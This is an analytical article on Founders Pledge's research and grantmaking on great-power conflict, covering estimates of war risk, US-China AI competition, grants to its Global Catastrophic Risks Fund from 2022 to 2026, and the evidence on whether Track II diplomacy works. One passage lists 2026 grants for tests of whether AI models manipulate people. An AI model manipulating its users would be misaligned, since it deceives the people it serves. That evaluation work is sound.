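In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare put the risk at 0.05% to 2% over the next century. He calculated this range by doubling his estimate for an extinction-level war, to allow for wars that permanently damage humanity's prospects without killing everyone. The range covers only catastrophes that a war causes directly. It excludes, for instance, cases in which rivalry ruins cooperation and someone then deploys a dangerous AI system by mistake, so the lower minimum doesn't necessarily mean Clare had become less worried about rivalry as a whole.

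In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill made the much stronger claim that most of the risk humanity faces comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. This claim and Ord's one-tenth could both be right. If a cold war lasts most of the century, most catastrophes would probably happen during it, including many that would have happened anyway.

### How Clare's view of AI changed

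Advanced AI was the example of a dangerous emerging technology in the 2021 summary, but in 2022 Clare treated it as one possibility among many. The lists of future weapons he cited also included nanotechnology, hypersonic missiles and antimatter. He had no clear view about which mattered most, and he called AI's share of the risk a key question. He never divided his 99% figure for technology between weapons, so it can't be used to estimate that share.

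Clare came closest to dividing the risk by cause in the low end of his 2023 extinction estimate. There he assumed that AI and four other dangers contributed equally, which makes AI a fifth of the direct risk.

Founders Pledge and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) later published a joint report on great-power competition over transformative technologies, partly to investigate MacAskill's claim. They argue that such competition has sped up the development of these technologies and has sometimes been the reason states developed them at all. They examine seven effects on catastrophic risk, in three groups: competition can make war more likely, make accidents more likely, and spread dangerous technologies to more actors. In one mechanism they describe, rivalry makes governments paranoid and leads them to build secretive bureaucracies.

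The two organisations were unsure how large these effects are, and in some cases whether they raise or lower risk. They concluded that competition is likely one of the biggest drivers of existential risk. MacAskill makes the stronger claim that most of the risk comes from such scenarios.

While Clare was at CIGI, he and Duncan Cass-Beggs led the writing of *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), which proposes an international agreement on AI.

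The current version of the 80,000 Hours profile describes how AI could cause a war before anyone uses it as a weapon. A country that pulls ahead in AI might grow its economy at an unprecedented rate, automate much of its military, win allies by sharing the technology, or learn to track or disable a rival's nuclear arsenal. A rival that expected this might attack while it still could, or rush its own AI development and accept more danger. This is another example of the commitment problem and one of the feedback loops missing from the 2022 model, though Clare did not quantify it.

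### Is there a military AI race?

Clare wrote in 2022 that military AI development wasn't yet an arms race, which he defined as rapid, simultaneous growth in rivals' military spending and production. He cited an estimate, reported by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Great powers were also spending less than 10% of GDP on their militaries, compared with about 75% in Germany and the Soviet Union at the height of World War II.

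Scharre's figure was good evidence that military AI was a small budget item in 2020. It can't show whether that is still true in 2026, and one country's spending in a single year can't show whether two rivals are racing. Defence budgets may also be a poor measure of AI competition, because companies do much of the work on advanced AI and governments can compete through trade policy.

The evidence of that wider competition is clearer. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and China's response make each other harsher. It warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. If that is right, competition over AI is already adding to the danger at the most likely flashpoint for a war between the two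 countries.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned with the think tank RAND. Perry World House expects the race between the United States and China to intensify as companies approach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The contributors consider whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before anyone has such a system.

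Governments have also started to cooperate. The UN General Assembly has set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss AI governance, and the Netherlands and South Korea have led international consultations on military AI. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, these efforts have been mostly disjointed and reactive because great powers and powerful companies want to use AI for their own advantage.

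## What did the report tell donors to fund, and what has Founders Pledge funded since?

Clare still had to tell donors what a few hundred thousand dollars could do about relations between nuclear powers. Founders Pledge notes in the report's summary that projects in this field often have large downsides as well as large upsides, so he had to consider the possible bad outcomes of each kind of project especially carefully.

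Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 5 units. Cutting the chance of harm to 1% raises the expected value to 9 units, even if the chance of success stays the same. This is why Clare looked for projects with little downside. But if the chance of harm is really 12%, the original project does more harm than good on average, and nobody can measure these probabilities well enough to rule that out.

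Clare also looked for work that other philanthropists were neglecting. He encouraged donors to support research and diplomacy on emerging technologies, because nuclear issues were better funded and he attributed most of the long-term risk to technology. He added that nuclear work might still be underfunded compared with other causes.

Clare found Track II diplomacy to be the most neglected kind of project. In Track II, scientists, businesspeople, retired officials and other private experts from rival states meet unofficially. (Track I is ordinary diplomacy between governments, and in Track 1.5 serving officials join the private experts.) He thought Track II could help settle disputes, especially when governments had stopped talking to each other.

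### The organisations Clare's research led to

Founders Pledge's *Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy* recommends a Beijing think tank hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The centre was the only English-language foreign policy think tank based in China, and it ran Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues. Founders Pledge judged this work to have "high upside, minimal downside" and estimated that American foundations gave less than $4 million a year in total to Track II.

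Clare's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute* recommended the institute of that name (SIPRI) for research on future wars and emerging technology. Donors could restrict their gifts to its work on great-power competition, but the restriction wouldn't help if SIPRI would have paid for the same work from its general budget anyway. This is a common problem with restricted gifts to large institutions.

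### The Fund's first two years

In 2022, Founders Pledge launched the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund), which pools donations. Its manager was Christian Ruhl, who had run a programme on the future of the global order at Perry World House. He had joined the organisation in November 2021, according to Founders Pledge's *Christian Ruhl*, about three months after Clare finished the report.

Founders Pledge promised in the launch announcement that the Fund would build on its recent research into great-power conflict and frontier technologies. The Fund would work on war between great powers, nuclear war, AI, biological catastrophes and emerging threats, with a special focus on international stability. If nobody had proposed a project Ruhl wanted, he planned to design it with an organisation, which he called active grantmaking.

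At first the Fund's own grants totaled far less than its advised grants, which its managers found and assessed but outside donors paid for. In 2023 the Fund granted $322,170, while advised grants totaled $5.51 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*. The Fund helped launch Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for catastrophes of all kinds. The Fund also paid the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to study an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons. The Fund's launch announcement had given that agreement as an example of what the Fund might support.

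Two of the largest gifts to diplomacy were advised grants. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists $200,000 for Pacific Forum, a research institute, in September 2023 and $2,504,000 for the Carnegie Endowment's Project Averting Armageddon in January 2024. Pacific Forum used its grant to resume the only US-China dialogue devoted to strategic nuclear issues, which had lost its US government funding in 2019. The Carnegie project included dialogues among the United States, China and Russia.

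Founders Pledge members also gave $160,000 to the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center, which held its first in-person Track II dialogue in nearly four years in Beijing in October 2023. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists funding for two further US-China dialogues on AI: $100,000 for one organised by the Brookings Institution, and €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks that the dialogue organiser INHR ran with a Chinese arms control association. It also lists $100,000 for a dialogue by Carnegie China, the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center's later name.

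In 2024 Founders Pledge tried to coordinate these efforts. It worked with the US National Academy of Sciences to design the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, a twice-yearly meeting of dialogue organisers, funders and American policymakers, and granted it $429,000. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* explains that dialogues had developed independently, so leading Chinese AI experts were being invited to several on similar topics while no dialogues covered other topics.

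That December, Founders Pledge began coordinating $300,000 for a Carnegie Endowment project on competition between the United States and China over AI. The money came from a syndicate of donors and the Fund, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*. Carnegie planned to work with AI companies and officials, hold Track II dialogues on extreme risks, and build safety into any future government partnership with AI companies.

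Much of the Fund's early money had little to do with rivalry between states. Giving What We Can's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists among the Fund's past recipients the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a Johns Hopkins effort to get better protective equipment into the American stockpile. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, recommended the Fund until it limited its recommendations to those of evaluators it had investigated and chosen to rely on, so its decision is weak evidence about the quality of the grants.

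### The 2025 grants

The Fund granted $1,676,315 to ten projects in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. The rounded amounts below add up to slightly more.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) and American Enterprise Institute (AEI) | $400,000 | Research and advocacy on how to end a nuclear war |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | New US-China-Russia dialogue on nuclear weapons and strategy |
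| CNAS | $250,000 | AI dialogue among the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| INHR | $200,000 | US-China dialogues on advanced AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Expertise in the US government on AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US-China dialogues on advanced AI |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Independent journalism about AI |
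| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control experts about AI |
| Brookings and the Hoover Institution | $50,000 | Briefing officials on US-China AI dialogues |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Backchannels between nuclear-armed rivals |

Four of these grants, to CNAS, INHR, the Institute for Security and Technology, and Brookings-Hoover, supported AI dialogues. They total $640,000, or 38% of the year's spending. But the CNAS dialogue is between partner countries, which Founders Pledge wanted to include because they make much of the equipment and many of the chips that advanced AI needs. The other three grants, for AI dialogues between rivals, total $390,000, or 23% of the year's spending, and part of that paid for planning and briefings rather than meetings.

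The Fund made the Inter Mediate grant through the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which Founders Pledge co-founded in 2025 so that several funders could back projects too large for one. The Consortium's first open call drew nearly 500 applications and led to 12 awards worth $5.44 million. Founders Pledge supported only one of the 12, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Inter Mediate's award totaled $440,000. The Fund paid about a tenth of that, which was less than 1% of the money awarded in the round.

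The Fund also took in far more than it spent. Donors contributed $8.25 million in 2025, much of it late in the year, and the balance in early December was $7.46 million, enough for more than four years of grants at the 2025 rate. Founders Pledge's lifetime totals imply that by the end of 2024 donors had given about $2.7 million and the Fund had granted $1.9 million. On its earlier impact page, Founders Pledge put those figures at $5.1 million and $2.1 million, and it doesn't explain the difference in either account.

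Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* still estimates total philanthropic funding for backchannel diplomacy involving the United States at only $1 million to $4 million a year. The bottom of that range looks too low. The Fund spent $680,000 on dialogues between rivals in 2025. Carnegie Corporation covered about $400,000 of Inter Mediate's award, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grant record lists $300,000 in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from around the world. These sums total almost $1.4 million, though Inter Mediate may spend its award over more than one year. Even so, the field receives very little money.

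### A turn towards testing AI

The Fund's priorities moved in 2026. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million, none of them for dialogue between rival powers:

- $500,000 to FAR.AI, for tests of whether AI models manipulate people;
- $301,600 to Future Matters, to coordinate about 130 organisations working on AI and biosecurity policy;
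- $200,000 to Apart Research, for manipulation tests the EU's AI Office could use when its enforcement powers began in August;
- $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, to defend Britain's AI safety institutions politically;
- $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, to make test results comparable.

Founders Pledge says the Fund has directed over $1 million to this work, but members gave $200,000 of the total separately, so about $965,000 came from the Fund itself.

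In October 2026 the Fund returned to relations between great powers with three smaller grants. It gave $100,000 to continue dialogues on AI and nuclear risk, and $80,000 for discussions and exercises on how fighting in space could lead to nuclear use, with Chinese and Russian scenarios. It also gave $70,000 for a feasibility study of an independent centre for monitoring space, which could help show that an accident in orbit wasn't an attack on nuclear command systems. The three make up about a fifth of what the Fund spent on the eight grants.

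The programme's leadership changed several times over this period. Ruhl moved to another funder in June 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Christian Ruhl*, although Founders Pledge lists him as a co-lead of the Fund into 2026. In January 2026, Founders Pledge's *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott* introduced Prescott, a molecular biologist and former American diplomat, as the new lead. By September, the lead was Matt Lerner, who has run Founders Pledge's research since July 2021, the month before Clare finished his report.

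Founders Pledge still presents cooperation between great powers as the idea that unites its work on nuclear risk, AI and biosecurity, but some of the 2026 grants fit that idea only loosely. For example, testing whether a chatbot manipulates its users would be worthwhile even if the United States and China were close allies.

### How much of this can be traced to Clare?

The launch announcement is direct evidence that Clare's research influenced the Fund. In its paper on Track II dialogues, Founders Pledge also cites two pages of his report as an earlier account of why they might work, and thanks him for comments.

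The grants broadly fit his advice. About 59% of the 2025 money went to AI, counting its overlap with biology, and 41% to nuclear weapons. But the AI grants are weaker evidence of the report's influence than the emphasis on Track II. By 2025 a funder could have become interested in AI without a four-year-old report, whereas few other philanthropists paid for Track II.

The clearest connection between the report and later funding is a grant made outside the Fund. Founders Pledge recommended the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center based on Clare's priorities, and its members then paid for the centre's 2023 dialogue. Founders Pledge's description of that grant repeats its case for the centre almost word for word, including the claim of high upside and minimal downside. SIPRI, the other organisation it recommended, isn't among the Fund's 2025 grantees.

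The Fund's largest grant of 2025 grew out of Ruhl's research rather than Clare's. Ruhl had studied what donors could do to the "right of boom", meaning after the first nuclear weapon goes off, when leaders would need some way to stop a limited exchange from growing. In his guide to nuclear risk, Founders Pledge suggested that the Fund could support such work. Ruhl then developed the $400,000 proposal with Jeffrey Lewis of CNS, who is working on it with Kori Schake of AEI. In his summary, Clare steers donors away from nuclear issues and towards technology, so it would be odd to credit him with this grant.

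Ruhl's own research also led Founders Pledge to recommend Track II (unofficial) dialogues. He studied hotlines between rival governments and why they fail in a crisis, and Founders Pledge recommended the dialogues as another way of keeping contact. He came from a programme on great powers and technology, so he might well have favoured such grants without Clare's report.

Pacific Forum was already holding its nuclear dialogue with American government money before Clare joined Founders Pledge in 2019. Founders Pledge was also only one of several groups with a say in the Consortium's projects. Clare probably gave the Fund its initial theme and made Track II an obvious option, while Ruhl and his successors chose most of the particular projects for their own reasons.

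### How Track II is supposed to work

Founders Pledge's paper tries to explain how Track II meetings could change what a state does, a question that advocates often answer vaguely by talking about building trust. It draws on published studies and interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers.

The first mechanism is information. In a security dilemma, one state arms because it feels unsafe, its rival takes this as a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. Founders Pledge gives the Soviet biological weapons programme as an example. Ken Alibek, who defected from it, recalled that Soviet officials took defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland as proof of a secret American weapons programme. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this. But Alibek also wrote that the officials stayed certain even when their spies found no evidence,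 so they might not have believed visiting American scientists either.

A dialogue can be informative even if the participants aren't honest, because each side can notice whom the other sends, who defers to whom, and whether an eminent safety researcher gets a respectful hearing. Each side usually expects the other to report back to its government.

Experts can also do work that governments lack the time or knowledge for, which Founders Pledge calls a "diplomatic subsidy". They might draft technical parts of an agreement, or propose an idea for an official who would be embarrassed if it were rejected. If a new president breaks off official talks, unofficial ones can continue until the next administration. Some participants later join governments.

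The mechanism Founders Pledge finds most convincing is that dialogues can bring a danger to the attention of several governments at once. A session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, and foreign donors have few other ways to influence policy in China. The concentration of power there may even help. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that scientists at the Pugwash conferences, a long-running series of East-West meetings, could have a large effect in the Soviet Union because winning over the general secretary was enough to overcome the rest of the system. Founders Pledge warns that China may not work the same way.

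The last mechanism is communication in a crisis. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first raised this fear in Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues, and that the Pentagon's leaders heard of it and called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. This is the best recent example in the paper, but the claim about the dialogues depends on one anonymous interview.

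### Does it work?

The strongest historical case is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Negotiators needed to tell secret nuclear tests from earthquakes, but the Soviets disliked the idea of foreign inspectors. Pugwash participants proposed sealed seismic detectors, or "black boxes". Governments never used them under the treaty, but President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission credited the proposal with a breakthrough in deadlocked talks.

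Supporters also credit unofficial talks with helping to produce the Oslo Accords and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Founders Pledge cautions that self-promotion makes some of these claims hard to assess. People study Pugwash and Oslo because something happened afterwards, so these cases show how much a dialogue can achieve at its best but very little about the average one.

Statistical evidence is scarce. Tobias Böhmelt compared attempts to mediate conflicts and found that official diplomacy was generally more effective than unofficial diplomacy, but that the two together were about 1.2 times as effective as official diplomacy alone. Founders Pledge considers this weak evidence, because governments that welcome extra talks may already be inclined to settle. Böhmelt studied mediation, whereas most of the Fund's dialogues are meant to prevent a war between states that aren't fighting.

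Many organisers cite psychological research that found contact between groups reduces prejudice. A 2006 meta-analysis found a modest average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice. Founders Pledge does not rely on this research because prejudice may not be what divides two governments, and making a few experts friendlier may not change national policy.

The evidence on the dialogues that Founders Pledge has supported mostly shows that people met. Pacific Forum's participants met in person for the first time in five years, and Reuters reported that Chinese delegates gave assurances that China wouldn't threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan. These assurances are useful to hear, but they don't show that Chinese policy changed or that the delegates described it accurately. The Carnegie-Tsinghua group discussed recommendations for the next month's summit between Presidents Biden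 and Xi, but Founders Pledge doesn't identify any that the presidents adopted. The Brookings dialogue helped both sides agree on what terms such as "autonomy" mean, which Founders Pledge says may influence official talks.

The downsides are more than "minimal". One interviewee told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. Participants can exaggerate their country's military abilities, which can intensify the competition organisers hope to reduce. Soviet and East German intelligence placed agents in Western peace movements. Badly run talks can also interfere with official ones. Founders Pledge recommends debriefing participants, demanding evidence for their claims and keeping governments informed. It thinks the benefits often outweigh the risks, but this is a judgement, since nobody has counted how often dialogues backfire.

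Dialogues cost little enough to be a reasonable bet even if most achieve nothing, provided they rarely do harm. Donors could learn more from them by asking organisers beforehand which decision they hope to influence, and checking afterwards what officials did. The Consortium now asks applicants for something similar. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) requires them to name the people they want to influence and the changes they expect, and gives low priority to meetings with no plan for measurable changes in policy, practice or coordination. The funders expected to announce their choices in late 2026.
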